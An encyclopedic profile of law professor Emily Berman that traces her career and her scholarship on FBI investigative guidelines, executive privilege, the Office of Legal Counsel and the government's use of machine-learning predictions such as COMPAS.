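# Emily Berman: from national security lawyer to University of Houston law professor

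## Who is Emily Berman, and what path led to the University of Houston?

Emily Berman is an American legal scholar who studies how law constrains the executive branch, the part of the US government that the president leads. It includes the FBI, the Justice Department and the intelligence agencies. She holds the William B. Bates Distinguished Chair in Law at the University of Houston Law Center, where she has taught since 2014. Before teaching, she was a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, a research and advocacy organization in New York. Her contributor page on Lawfare, *Emily Berman*, lists her main research areas as national security law, which is the site's subject, and the separation of powers, the constitutional division of authority among Congress, the president and the courts.

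Readers interested in AI and government mostly come across Emily Berman through two law review articles, *A Government of Laws and Not of Machines* (2018) and *Individualized Suspicion in the Age of Big Data* (2020). Both concern machine-learning predictions, which are estimates that a computer model makes about a new case using patterns in past data. In the first article, Berman works out which government decisions should rest on such predictions, and in the second, whether an accurate prediction can justify a search. She came to these questions after about a decade of work on the much older problem of how to hold officials with broad and often secret powers to the law.

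### Duke, New York University and the Second Circuit

Berman studied political science at Duke University and then law at New York University (NYU), graduating magna cum laude with a J.D., the standard American professional law degree. She was also editor-in-chief of the *NYU Law Review*, according to *Emily Berman*, her official University of Houston Law Center biography. Students run most American law reviews, selecting and editing articles written by law professors. Judges and law schools pay attention to this leadership role when they hire.

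She holds a second NYU degree, an LL.M. (a master's degree in law) in international law. *Emily Berman*, a profile from NYU's Institute for International Law and Justice, lists her as one of the institute's scholars from 2002 to 2005.

After law school, Berman clerked for Judge John M. Walker Jr. of the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which hears federal appeals from New York, Connecticut and Vermont. Clerks to appeals judges read the parties' briefs, research the law and help draft opinions, usually for a year. Many future law professors start their careers as clerks.

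### The Brennan Center

Berman joined the liberty and national security program at the Brennan Center for Justice, a nonprofit law and policy institute based at NYU School of Law. The center, named after Supreme Court justice William J. Brennan Jr., combines scholarship with lawsuits, lobbying and public education. The program aims for effective security policy that respects "constitutional values and the rule of law," according to *Elizabeth Goitein*, Just Security's profile of one of the program's directors.

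Berman was counsel at the Brennan Center for Justice and held a Katz Fellowship there at the same time. The author's note in Berman (2009), a report for the Center, lists both titles and describes a job divided among litigation, advocacy and scholarship. According to Just Security's *Emily Berman*, she developed policy recommendations, drafted reports and pressed for changes in US security policy where it affected civil liberties. She wrote one of those reports on executive privilege, the president's claimed right to withhold information from Congress, according to the Brennan Center for Justice's *Executive privilege system broken report finds*.

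Her colleagues there worked on the same questions. Aziz Huq, who directed the liberty and national security project for a time, worked on presidential power and habeas corpus (a prisoner's right to have a court review the detention) and was counsel in cases about American citizens detained in Iraq. He thanked Berman in the acknowledgments of a Brennan Center report. Frederick A.O. Schwarz Jr., the Center's chief counsel, testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee in March 2009 in support of an independent commission of inquiry into American counterterrorism practices. In his testimony, *Getting to the Truth Through a Nonpartisan Commission of Inquiry* (Schwarz, 2009), he argued that the executive branch has gathered significant new powers in every period of crisis and has abused some of them.

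### From advocacy to a faculty post

Berman stayed at the Brennan Center for four years, according to *Emily Berman*, a short University of Michigan Law School biography from her third year at Houston. She then held a one-year Furman Fellowship at NYU, which supports people preparing to teach law. The fellowship's main benefit is time to write, since law schools hire largely on published articles and practicing lawyers have few hours to work on them.

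She then spent two years as a visiting assistant professor at Brooklyn Law School. In legal academia, that title usually means a fixed-term post in which someone teaches a reduced load, writes, and applies for permanent jobs. Berman got one at Houston and started in the fall of 2014.

### Houston since 2014

She arrived as an assistant professor on the tenure track, the probationary period before a university decides on a permanent appointment. By 2018–19 she was an associate professor, according to the University of Houston Law Center's *Faculty Research & Scholarship 2018-2019*. The booklet lists the two machine-learning articles, the second still forthcoming, and *Digital Searches, the Fourth Amendment, and the Magistrates' Revolt* (2018), which is about how judges handle searches of digital devices and data. Her AI work therefore falls within a short, busy period in the middle of her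 Houston years.

Berman's promotion to full professor took a few years. In December 2021, *Prophylactic Surveillance Rules* (Berman, 2021), her abstract for a constitutional law forum, still listed her as an associate professor, now holding the Royce R. Till professorship. The University of Houston Law Center's *Faculty Scholarship 2022-2023* lists her as a full professor with the same named post.

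Two further appointments took effect on September 1, 2024, according to University of Houston Law Center's *UH Law Center announces new faculty hires, recognitions, and promotions for 2024-2025* (2024). One was the Bates Chair, an honor attached to a professorship, with no separate duties. The law school's dean, Leonard Baynes, ranked chairs and professorships as the highest academic award the university can give. The Bates Chair commemorates Colonel William B. Bates, a Houston attorney who served on the university's Board of Regents. Its previous holder was the late Michael Olivas, who had directed the law school's institute on higher education law.

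In the other appointment, assistant dean for faculty development, Berman helps colleagues improve their scholarship and get it read. She took over from Dave Fagundes, a professor who had held the post since at least 2018–19. In University of Houston Law Center's *UH Law Center Professor Berman named new Assistant Dean for Faculty Development* (2024), Baynes said that faculty members had frequently suggested her, citing among other things the quality of her scholarship and her leadership of the faculty appointments committee. The committee post is firmer evidence than the praise, which is expected from a dean in a press release, and it means Berman already helped choose who joined the school.

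She still holds both positions, according to the current University of Houston Law Center directory. The directory also lists AI specialists, such as Seth Chandler, who directs a Center on AI, Law and the Legal Profession, but Berman's entry mentions no AI post. In August 2025, the university made her available to journalists to discuss presidential power. In the Law Center's *UH Law Professor Emily Berman Available to Discuss Local and Federal Power* (2025), she criticized the Trump administration's attempt to take over the Washington, D.C., police force, saying it relied on an emergency that did not exist and went beyond what the statute allowed.

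Her teaching follows the same lines. Her official biography lists constitutional law, federal courts and national security. The federal courts course covers which disputes federal judges may hear, an important question in national security law because the government often argues that they may not hear a case at all. *UH Law Center Professor Emily Berman Awarded for Outstanding Work*, a 2021 magazine item from the University of Houston Law Center about a prize for one of her articles on government oversight, adds foreign relations law, which deals with how the Constitution divides power over treaties, diplomacy and war. Berman also co-wrote, with Stephen Dycus, William Banks, Peter Raven-Hansen and Stephen Vladeck, teaching materials on national security law and counterterrorism law that reach students well beyond Houston.

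### The law that Berman works with

National security law is a collection of rules on the president's power to use military force, intelligence collection, the detention and trial of suspected terrorists, government secrecy, and how Congress and the courts supervise all this. Supervision is the hard part, because a person whose phone the government secretly taps does not normally find out and so cannot easily sue. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court turned away a group of lawyers, journalists and human rights organizations because they could not show that the surveillance they objected to had reached them or certainly would. Much of the field therefore concerns other checks, such as reports to Congress, inspectors general, and rules that agencies write for themselves.

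The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, is the constitutional limit that matters most in Berman's work. It also allows a judge to issue a warrant only on probable cause, and the warrant must specify the place to search and the people or things to seize. The framers had in mind the general warrants of the colonial period, which let British officers search almost anywhere they liked. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), a case about an FBI listening device on the outside of a telephone booth, government action has counted as a search, even without physical entry, if it intrudes on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable.

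Probable cause is the level of suspicion that police generally need for an arrest or a full search. The Supreme Court has described it as a "fair probability," judged on all the circumstances together, and has refused to attach a number. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), police found cocaine behind the back armrest of a car with three men in it, and arrested all three when none would say whose it was. If exactly one man owned the drugs, and each was equally likely to be the owner, the chance that any given man owned them was only one in three. The Court upheld the arrest without calculating those odds. It said that percentages cannot capture the standard, and that it was reasonable to infer that any or all of the men knew about the cocaine and controlled it.

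Reasonable suspicion is a lower standard, and it permits less. It comes from *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), in which a Cleveland detective saw men repeatedly walk past a store and peer in the window, and concluded that they were planning a robbery. He stopped them, patted down their clothing and found guns. The Court allowed the stop and the frisk. An officer who can point to specific facts suggesting a crime, rather than just a hunch, may stop a person briefly to investigate, and may frisk them for weapons if there is reason to think they are armed and dangerous.

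Both standards are forms of individualized suspicion, the requirement that the government have grounds for suspecting the particular person it stops, searches or arrests. In *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), police with a warrant to search a tavern and its bartender for drugs also searched the customers, and found heroin on one of them, Ybarra. The Court held that the search was unlawful despite the heroin, because a person's presence in a suspicious place is not, by itself, probable cause to search that person. The Court has allowed exceptions to the requirement, such as roadside sobriety checkpoints, where police stop drivers by a fixed rule without suspecting any of them. But in *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000) it rejected checkpoints whose main purpose was to find drugs.

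In the 1970s a Senate committee led by Frank Church uncovered decades of spying on Americans by the FBI, the CIA and the National Security Agency. Its chief counsel was Frederick Schwarz, who later held the same title at the Brennan Center. Congress responded to the committee's findings with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC). The Chief Justice picks the court's members from among federal trial judges, who serve in addition to their regular duties. They rule on government requests for foreign intelligence surveillance, mostly in secret and usually after hearing only from the government's lawyers.

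The FISC also applies a different probable cause standard. A judge who approves a wiretap in a criminal case must find probable cause to believe that someone is committing a crime. For a traditional FISC order, the judge must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one, although for an American the definition of an agent mostly involves conduct that is or may be criminal. In 2008 Congress gave the court a second task, which doesn't require a finding about each target. For surveillance aimed at foreigners outside the United States, the judges review the government's general procedures for choosing targets and handling what it collects, and intelligence officials pick the individual targets.

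## What has Berman argued about surveillance and executive power?

Most of the limits on the FBI's domestic investigations come from Justice Department rules, because Congress has never passed a charter defining the Bureau's purpose and powers. The Church committee asked for a charter, and Attorney General Edward Levi issued guidelines in 1976 to avoid one. His successors have rewritten them several times. In *Domestic Intelligence*, a 2011 Brennan Center report, Berman criticized the version that Attorney General Michael Mukasey had issued in 2008 and the Obama administration had kept. She objected mainly that agents could now use intrusive methods on someone without any fact pointing to wrongdoing.

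### What the 2008 guidelines let agents do

Levi's guidelines required stronger grounds for more intrusive investigations. An allegation of political violence was enough to open a preliminary investigation, but this normally lasted 90 days at most, and agents could not recruit new informants for it. For a full investigation, they needed "specific and articulable facts" and approval from headquarters. The number of open domestic security cases fell from 4,868 in 1976 to a few dozen by 1982. Later attorneys general relaxed the rules, especially John Ashcroft, who let agents attend political meetings and religious services without a factual reason to suspect anyone there after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

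Mukasey added a new lowest level of investigation, the assessment. To start one, an agent needs only an authorized purpose, such as preventing crime, protecting national security or collecting foreign intelligence. The agent needs no information suggesting that the person or group has done or plans to do anything wrong. The guidelines don't require a supervisor's approval or a report to headquarters, and they set no time limit.

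The agent can then search public sources, send an informant to a mosque or a political meeting, and watch a person's home or follow them indefinitely. The agent can also question people while pretending to be someone else, which the FBI calls a pretext interview. Even if this clears the person, the FBI can keep the information and share it with other agencies.

The higher levels of investigation do require a factual basis. A preliminary investigation requires some information or allegation of a possible crime or security threat. It lasts six months and can be extended once for another six. A full investigation requires a "reasonable indication" and has no time limit. Wiretaps are allowed only in full investigations and must also comply with surveillance statutes.

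The FBI's internal manual restores some of the missing checks, including time limits, regular file reviews and supervisors' approval for certain techniques. Berman welcomed these checks but thought they belonged in the guidelines, since the FBI can change its manual more easily and publishes only part of it. The FBI had blacked out the rules on undercover attendance at religious and political gatherings in the public copy, though it had marked them unclassified. The manual also bars investigations based solely on race, religion or protected speech, but an agent can still count any of these as one reason among several.

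Berman acknowledged that nobody outside the government knew how agents were using assessments, so her evidence was mostly about earlier powers. In 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general reviewed the FBI's use of national security letters, with which agents demand records from companies without a judge's order, and found violations in 22 of 77 files. After September 11, the government registered more than 83,000 people under a program aimed mainly at men from Muslim-majority countries, sought out 8,000 Arab and Muslim men for interviews, and detained more than 5,000 foreign nationals. According to Berman, none of them was convicted of a terrorist crime. That is a strong case against dragnets but a weaker one against assessments, which can involve as little as an afternoon spent checking a tip.

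Her most important proposal was to forbid agents from using informants, physical surveillance or pretext interviews unless they have some factual basis for suspecting wrongdoing. She also wanted agents to use the least intrusive method likely to work, and to consider race, religion or ethnicity only as part of a description of a specific suspect. She proposed restoring time limits and written prior approval to the guidelines. The Justice Department's inspector general would report every year, with a public version, on how often agents used each technique and what it produced. Congress would hold its own hearings or order audits.

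### The cost to investigators

The FBI's best argument was that prevention is harder if agents need facts before they can look into someone, because they may never find those facts. Officials said that under the old rules, for example, an agent could use these techniques to find out whether someone in a bar was selling drugs, but not whether someone there was raising money for Hezbollah.

Berman replied that the comparison was wrong because Ashcroft's guidelines for ordinary crimes had no assessment stage. Even in a preliminary inquiry, which required some facts, agents needed a supervisor's permission for a pretext interview. There was also reason to be stricter in intelligence cases, because a defendant can challenge a wiretap at trial, but the target of an intelligence investigation may never learn of it.

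She also disputed that the FBI had lacked information before September 11. An agent in Phoenix had written a memo warning about Middle Eastern men enrolling in flight schools, and managers failed to act on it. More collection would give analysts more to read. The memo shows that agents could produce a valuable warning under stricter rules, but one case cannot show that those rules never hindered an investigation. Berman's argument is harder to apply to an attacker whom nobody has reported and who has left no obvious trail.

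The Brennan Center continued to make this complaint after Berman left. *Focusing the FBI*, a Center report written after the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol, still found few limits on agents' power to search broadly for potential threats.

### The surveillance court and the database

As a law professor, Berman turned to court-supervised surveillance. In *The Two Faces of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court* (2016), she distinguished the court's original job of ruling on individual applications from its newer job of approving rules for whole programs. The newer job resembles that of a regulatory agency, and she looked for better safeguards in administrative law, which governs how agencies make rules.

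In *When Database Queries Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2017), Berman argued that some queries of data the government has already collected should count as searches in their own right. On the traditional view, the Fourth Amendment governs how the government obtains information, and officials who lawfully hold a message can look at it again without conducting a new search. Her argument matters for the surveillance of foreigners abroad that Congress authorized in 2008. Intelligence agencies also pick up messages that Americans exchange with those foreigners, and the FBI has searched the collected messages for information about particular Americans.

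Courts have since moved toward her position. In *United States v. Hasbajrami* (2019), a federal appeals court treated such a query as a separate event that must itself be reasonable under the Fourth Amendment. In a ruling released in January 2025, the trial judge in the case found that the FBI had needed a warrant for its queries, but she did not exclude the evidence.

### Executive privilege

Congress cannot check the executive branch without knowing what it does. *Executive Privilege* (Berman, 2009) starts with the dispute over the George W. Bush administration's firing of several US attorneys, the chief federal prosecutors in their districts. Congress wanted to know whether the White House had politicized the Justice Department. Bush invoked executive privilege to stop his former counsel Harriet Miers and former aide Karl Rove from testifying or even appearing. The House of Representatives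 sued over the subpoenas to Miers and the White House chief of staff, and the dispute was still unresolved many months later.

Berman counted only four such disputes that had gone to court. Neither side could be sure of the rules, and the president, who already had the documents, gained from every delay. Each president since Nixon had formally claimed the privilege only a handful of times, but she thought these numbers understated the problem because committees that expect a refusal probably ask for less.

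As a remedy, she drafted a complete statute. It would presume that the president's communications are privileged, but Congress could overcome the presumption by showing a specific legislative or oversight need for the information. Credible evidence of related lawbreaking by the executive branch would always count as a specific need. Officials would have to appear in person, claim the privilege question by question, and list every document they withheld. If negotiations failed, either chamber could vote to sue before a three-judge panel, with a direct appeal to the Supreme Court.

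Berman (2009) also made the case in a newspaper piece, *Deal Showcases Need to Fix Executive Privilege*, arguing that no claim of privilege should keep necessary information from Congress. She reworked the report as a law review article, *Executive Privilege Disputes Between Congress and the President*.

The main objection to Berman's draft is that advisers will stop speaking frankly. Rozell, a political scientist, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that presidents and their staffs must be able to deliberate without fearing that every word may become public. The draft protects sensitive diplomatic and law enforcement information when disclosure is likely to cause harm. But it stops protecting presidential communications once Congress shows that it needs them, and no judge weighs the president's reasons for secrecy in the particular case. Berman defended this fixed rule as more predictable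 and argued that withholding necessary information burdens Congress more than disclosing it burdens the president.

The Supreme Court has since made that rule harder to defend. In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), the justices told lower courts to consider Congress's need and the burden on the presidency before enforcing subpoenas for a president's personal financial records. The case did not involve executive privilege, but it would be odd for the Court to protect a president's financial records more carefully than his conversations with advisers.

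Congress never passed Berman's proposed statute. Shaub (2020), in *The Executive's Privilege*, found that the Supreme Court had never decided a privilege case arising from congressional oversight. Without such a ruling, the executive branch had developed its own theory, under which it can refuse a subpoena without consequence. Judges also have trouble devising a remedy. Peterson (2024) proposes a method from baseball salary disputes, in which each side submits a detailed final offer and the judge must choose one of them. That would give both sides a reason to be moderate, which court review under Berman's proposal would not necessarily do.

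### The Office of Legal Counsel

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) wrote many of the opinions the executive branch relies on in these disputes. The office has about two dozen career lawyers and a head appointed by the president, and it answers legal questions for the rest of the executive branch. Its opinions bind the executive branch unless the attorney general or the president overrules them. Because judges avoid disputes between Congress and the president, an OLC opinion may be the only ruling ever issued on a question.

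Berman (2021), in *Weaponizing the Office of Legal Counsel*, argued that these opinions also strengthen the president against Congress. Suppose a House committee subpoenas a close White House adviser. OLC holds that such advisers don't have to appear. If the House holds the adviser in contempt, a statute directs the local US attorney to take the matter to a grand jury. But in a 1984 opinion, OLC concluded that prosecutors need not do this when an official was carrying out the president's claim of privilege. The House can sue, but that takes months or years, during which the president can tell the public that the refusal follows established law.

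The advisers' immunity may be less established in law than it sounds. Berman traced it to a 1972 memo by William Rehnquist, then the head of OLC and later chief justice, who warned that any generalizations from the history were "necessarily tentative and sketchy." Later OLC lawyers repeated his conclusion but dropped the warning. By 2019 they could cite about a dozen of the office's own opinions and call the immunity long recognized. When federal judge John Bates examined the claim in 2008, the government could offer only two OLC opinions as authority, and he found them unpersuasive.

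This can happen even if OLC's lawyers aren't partisan. They consider it their duty to defend the presidency, and an opinion is often the opening position in a negotiation, so they have reason to ask for a lot. They also tend not to write down their refusals. If they think a plan is unlawful, they help find a lawful alternative and write an opinion approving that. Every president benefits from a strong presidency, so the office's consistency under presidents of both parties is weak evidence of neutrality, though the office often cites it.

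Congress has no office like OLC. Its past legal arguments are scattered through old briefs and committee reports, and its members have little reason to hold out for a principle when a compromise would get them the documents. Berman admitted that she had no statistical measure of how much OLC's opinions matter. Trump often defied Congress without an OLC opinion, so the opinions probably help most when a president needs to look lawful to the public.

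Her most developed remedy was an equivalent office for Congress, perhaps within the Congressional Research Service, whose nonpartisan lawyers already advise members. Each chamber could treat the office's opinions on the separation of powers as the official congressional position unless members voted otherwise. To show what such an office might achieve, she cited a 2020 finding by Congress's audit agency that Trump had broken the law by withholding military aid from Ukraine. The finding changed the public debate. The Senate had tried to create such an office in 1978, but the House would not agree. Berman considered Congress's lack of will the greatest obstacle.

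She also suggested that OLC include the best opposing arguments in its opinions, or even that it become independent of the Justice Department. In a footnote, she acknowledged a point made by Walter Dellinger, a former head of the office, that a president may have less confidence in an independent OLC and so pay less attention to it. Margulies, in *Reforming Lawyers into Irrelevance*, also objects to making the office more like a court.

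Berman answered that ignoring an independent office would hurt a president politically. In 2011, President Obama rejected OLC's view that he needed congressional authorization for military action in Libya, adopted the view of the State Department's legal adviser, and drew criticism from other lawyers. But he continued the operation, so the example supports Dellinger at least as well as it supports Berman. Her proposal for a congressional office is the better idea, since that office wouldn't need the president's confidence.

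The article won the first annual Excellence in Oversight Research Award from the Levin Center at Wayne State University Law School, which judged it the year's most outstanding work on government oversight. *Briefcase*, the University of Houston Law Center's magazine, credits it with explaining OLC's part in oversight disputes and suggesting how Congress could fight back. The explanation of OLC's part was the new contribution. Prominent scholars had championed offices like OLC as a way to keep presidents from acting illegally, as Pearlstein recounts in *Lawyering the Presidency* (2021), while Berman examined how OLC's opinions affect Congress.

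The Levin Center was a sympathetic judge because Elise Bean, who runs its Washington office, had urged Congress in 2020 to produce bipartisan legal opinions that could rebut OLC's. In *Testimony of Elise J. Bean* (2021), she told a congressional subcommittee that Congress needed to strengthen its ability to get information from the executive branch.

### OLC in Trump's second term

Berman's public comments in 2025 on the takeover of the Washington police concerned emergency powers. Maurer (2026), in *This OLC Opinion Is 'Bullshit'*, calls OLC a flashpoint in the debate over whether the administration obeys the law, and notes that the Justice Department resisted publishing an opinion on the military's counternarcotics campaign. Berman's article deals only with OLC opinions that are public, which critics can read and answer. She also warned that OLC's opinions would lose value if people stopped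 believing the office was independent. Secrecy makes that belief harder to sustain.

Other recent opinions fit her account more closely. The Justice Department's *Office of Legal Counsel* page lists one from April 2026 on the constitutionality of the Presidential Records Act, the 1978 law that makes a president's official records public property. In another, OLC concluded, with qualifications, that executive privilege can cover a president's conversations with private advisers. Executive Functions' *OLC's Strange Opinion on Private Advisers* criticizes the office for overstating the law and questions why the White House asked, since it named no adviser or subject. Berman's article suggests one possible reason: the White House will already have an opinion to cite when Congress asks about a private adviser.

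## When does Berman think government should rely on machine-learning predictions?

In her 2018 paper *A Government of Laws and Not of Machines*, Berman argues that officials should use machine-learning predictions when the law leaves them a wide choice, such as where to send police patrols. She thinks they should not use them when the law tightly limits a decision, such as whether to deny someone bail.

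### From security programs to computer models

As far as the article shows, Berman came to machine learning through the security programs that were starting to use it. By October 2016, more than sixty local police departments were using the company PredPol's forecasts of where crimes might occur. FBI agents answered 48 questions about a terrorism suspect, including whether the person was a religious convert, and a formula used the answers to score the likelihood of violence. Customs officials had risk scores for cargo, vehicles and people crossing the land border. The Department of Homeland Security wanted software to estimate whether an applicant would become a "positively contributing member of society." Berman knew the list was incomplete because agencies report their security-related data mining to Congress in a classified annex.

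Berman thanked Aziz Huq, her former Brennan Center colleague, and participants in a 2018 Association of American Law Schools session on technology and civil rights for their comments. She also thanked James Winkle and Seth Chandler, a Houston colleague, for patiently explaining the more technical parts of machine learning.

### How a model learns to predict

Most predictive models learn from examples with known answers. To build a model that recognizes cats, programmers give a computer training data, in this case a large set of pictures labeled "cat" or "not cat." An algorithm, which is a set of instructions, looks for patterns in the pictures and produces a model. The programmers then try the model on test data, pictures they held back, without showing it the labels. This checks whether the model can recognize cats it hasn't already seen, which it must do to be useful.

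A security program might learn from travel records labeled by whether each traveler turned out to be dangerous. A false positive is a wrong prediction that someone is a threat, and a false negative is a failure to spot a real one. Programmers can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

Berman explained that machine learning is hard to apply to security partly because terrorist attacks are too rare to give a model enough examples. Fraud models have plenty, since about ten million of the 900 million credit cards in the United States are used fraudulently each year. A model also cannot learn from false positives that stay hidden. If a judge jails a defendant as likely to flee, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have come to court.

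She expected many technical problems to shrink over time, so she set them aside and asked whether anything would still be wrong with using models that were right 99 percent of the time.

### What is left at 99 percent accuracy

Berman's answer depends on what the rule of law is for. Drawing on standard legal theory, she wrote that it lets people plan their lives, limits arbitrary power, and makes government legitimate. She thought three traits of machine learning would threaten these values no matter how accurate the models became.

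One trait is opacity, since even the programmers may be unable to say why a complex model flagged a particular person. Drivers know to slow down to avoid being caught by a radar gun, but travelers can't plan around a model without knowing which innocent habits it treats as suspicious. If people are told only that a computer picked them, they can't dispute the basis for the decision and a judge can't review it. Berman also cited research showing that people accept government decisions more readily when they think the process is fair.

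The errors are also arbitrary. If an agency screens 100 airline passengers and can choose between two models that are each right about 85 of them, each model misjudges 15 people, but not necessarily the same 15. Whether a harmless passenger ends up on a no-fly list then depends on which model the agency chose. A model also leaves out facts that nobody entered. For example, a defendant may look exactly like someone who will flee but have resolved, after this arrest, to start over.

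Even a small error rate affects many people in a large population. Berman wrote that a model that predicts terrorism with 99 percent accuracy would identify three million suspects if it examined 300 million Americans. If 3,000 of those Americans really were terrorists, the model would catch 2,970 of them and wrongly flag almost three million other people, so only about one suspect in a thousand would be a terrorist.

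This calculation assumes that the model is equally accurate for terrorists and everyone else. A model that labeled all 300 million people harmless would be 99.999 percent accurate but identify no terrorists. Berman made the same point in a footnote, using an example of one terrorist among a hundred people. An accuracy of 99 percent is therefore easier to achieve than it sounds when threats are rare, but it would be extraordinary for bail decisions, because missed court dates are fairly common.

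### COMPAS and the choice of what is fair

The last trait is that the people who build a model make choices its users cannot see. Berman's best example is COMPAS, a commercial risk score that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly labeled Black defendants as future offenders at about twice the rate for white defendants. The company that made COMPAS disputed the finding.

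Several research teams tried to correct the error, but Berman argued that it was a design choice. The model's makers had aimed for scores that were equally accurate for each race. Four groups of researchers showed that a model designed this way will produce unequal rates of false positives when the races have different recorded rates of reoffending.

In one group of 100 people, 50 reoffend, and in another group of 100, 20 do. A model flags 80 percent of the reoffenders in each group, and 80 percent of the people it flags in each group reoffend. It therefore flags 50 people in the first group, ten of them wrongly, and 20 in the second, four of them wrongly. The first group has 50 people who do not reoffend and the second has 80, so the false positive rate is 20 percent in the first group and 5 percent in the second.

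Equal accuracy and equal false positive rates are both reasonable ideas of fairness. Choosing which one a court should prefer is a matter of policy rather than mathematics, and in Berman's view the programmers at a private company had made that choice without public debate.

The example is less specific to machine learning than Berman implied. Coglianese describes COMPAS as a non-learning algorithm in *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning*. Anyone using a formula to score people, even one worked out on paper, would face the same choice.

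### The discretion continuum

None of this led Berman to reject machine learning in government. She ranked decisions on a "discretion continuum" by how tightly existing law constrains the official who makes them. Officials generally face stricter legal requirements when a mistake would do more harm, so a decision's place on the continuum roughly indicates how much is at stake.

| Decision | What the law requires | Berman's view of predictions |
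|---|---|---|
| Where to send patrols | Almost nothing, apart from general limits such as equal protection | Suitable |
| Which suitcase to search at the border | No suspicion of the traveler | Suitable |
| Whether to stop and frisk someone | Reasonable suspicion | Open to debate |
| Whether to arrest someone or search a home | Probable cause | Unsuitable |
| Whether to jail a defendant as dangerous before trial | Clear and convincing evidence of a threat | Unsuitable |

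Berman recommended using machine-learning models where the law does least to control officials, even though the models are opaque. She argued that an official with a free choice may otherwise rely on a hunch or a prejudice, and a model could do better. A federal court approved bag searches without suspicion on the New York subway partly because the police chose whom to search by a fixed formula. Berman suggested that a model could likewise choose the stations and dates. A mistake would delay a passenger by a few minutes.

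Berman saw less to gain from predictions where the law tightly constrains officials' decisions. An officer who wants to arrest someone must already have evidence and be ready to explain it to a judge, which limits both prejudice and wasted effort. A model that gives a conclusion without reasons would weaken that protection. She also argued that a statistical likelihood alone cannot establish individualized suspicion.

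The case for using predictions in patrols depends on the data and the model being free of improper bias, a condition Berman put mostly in footnotes. Elsewhere in the article she explained why they may not be. In New York's stop-and-frisk records, 83 percent of the people stopped were Black or Hispanic, and a model trained on those records might use race to predict crime. Police also record more crime where they patrol more, so new data can seem to confirm an old forecast. In a Los Angeles test, a model predicted twice as much crime as human analysts did, but the people who had studied PredPol's method had a financial stake in the company. Patrols are a good use of predictions only if someone independent checks the results.

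Her case against using predictions in constrained decisions also has a drawback. For bail, rejecting a more accurate model could mean jailing more people who would have come to court. She conceded that models might be more accurate than the present system, that police sometimes give insincere reasons for stops, and that people under secret surveillance rarely get to challenge it. She still preferred imperfect human reasons, even if a model was more accurate.

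### Drug dogs, human judges and the No-Fly List

Police rely on drug-sniffing dogs, and courts accept their alerts, even though a dog can't explain how it reached its conclusion. Berman called this the most compelling parallel to machine-learning predictions but gave several reasons why it fails. Dogs must complete accredited training. They look for one thing, so people can usually avoid an alert by not carrying drugs. Officers can open the bag and find out at once whether the dog was right, and an innocent traveler suffers embarrassment but no lasting harm.

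These differences are real, but most of them aren't about opacity. A government could certify a model, limit it to finding drugs in luggage scans, and check every alert by opening the bag. Berman classed dog sniffs as loosely constrained decisions, but later described an alert as supplying probable cause to search a bag, which means an opaque tool is helping to justify a constrained decision. The comparison supports strict testing more than a ban.

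Berman doubted that having a human make the final decision, a commonly proposed safeguard for machine learning, would help much, because judges and police officers would not know how heavily to rely on a score, and people tend to trust computers too much. But she also cited an experiment in which people who saw an algorithm make a mistake trusted it less than a human forecaster, even when it performed better. Agencies can therefore test for over-reliance and reduce it. If a prediction leads only to an inquiry, and an officer then finds evidence that would justify a search by itself, the judge can review that evidence in the usual way.

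The No-Fly List is harder to place on the continuum. In a footnote, Berman described nominations to the list as high-discretion decisions, which would make them suitable for predictions. But she included the right to board an airplane among the interests that tight legal limits protect, and cited placement on the list as a decision that an algorithm cannot explain. A federal court held in *Latif v. Holder* (2014) that people on the list are entitled to notice and to reasons they can contest.

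It would make more sense to place the whole chain of decisions on the continuum according to its most serious likely result than to separate the official's nomination from the later decision to put the person on the list. If a prediction produced the nomination, the government may have little else to offer when the traveler asks for reasons. Berman left some room for this approach by saying that people who think current law protects too little can argue for treating a decision as more constrained. Her own 2011 proposals did that for physical surveillance by the FBI.

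### Coglianese's case for automated decisions

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks existing law can accommodate far more automation. In *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (2021), he compares a model to a thermometer. An official who fines a food company for storing food too warm has to show that the thermometer measures temperature accurately, but doesn't have to explain how it works. Similarly, an agency could describe a model's purpose and data in general terms and show that the model performs at least as well as the current process. Courts already defer to agencies on complex technical matters.

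Coglianese also reads the constitutional guarantee of due process differently. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court told judges to weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of error and the cost to the government. A model that makes fewer mistakes at lower cost should do well on that test. Coglianese fears the loss of empathy, and he suggests a right to human empathy rather than a right to a human decision.

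Coglianese's evidence is strongest against Berman's claim that human decisions lack the arbitrariness of computer models. He cites a 2011 study of the fifteen busiest judges in one Social Security office, whose rates of granting disability benefits ranged from under 10 percent to over 90 percent. Unless their cases differed greatly, an applicant's chances depended heavily on the judge. Coglianese thinks human decisions can also be black boxes, since a judge's stated reasons may be rationalizations.

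The thermometer comparison is less convincing for bail, because nobody can check a prediction about a jailed defendant the way they can check one thermometer against another. Coglianese suggests testing a model on randomly chosen cases that humans also decide. That would show whether the model agrees with the humans, but both could be wrong.

Reasons also help people find mistakes. The Regulatory Review's *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence* (2026) describes how an Arkansas program for assessing disabled patients reduced an amputee's home care because they had no "foot problems." The error is obvious once the reason is stated, but if nobody could read the model, it might have looked like an ordinary low score.

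Courts have given Coglianese some support. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let a trial judge consider a COMPAS score at sentencing even though its maker kept the method secret. As Coglianese explains, the court found it enough that the defendant could check the personal information that went into the score. Sentencing is close to the constrained end of Berman's continuum, so her argument works better as advice about what the law should protect than as a prediction of what courts will forbid.

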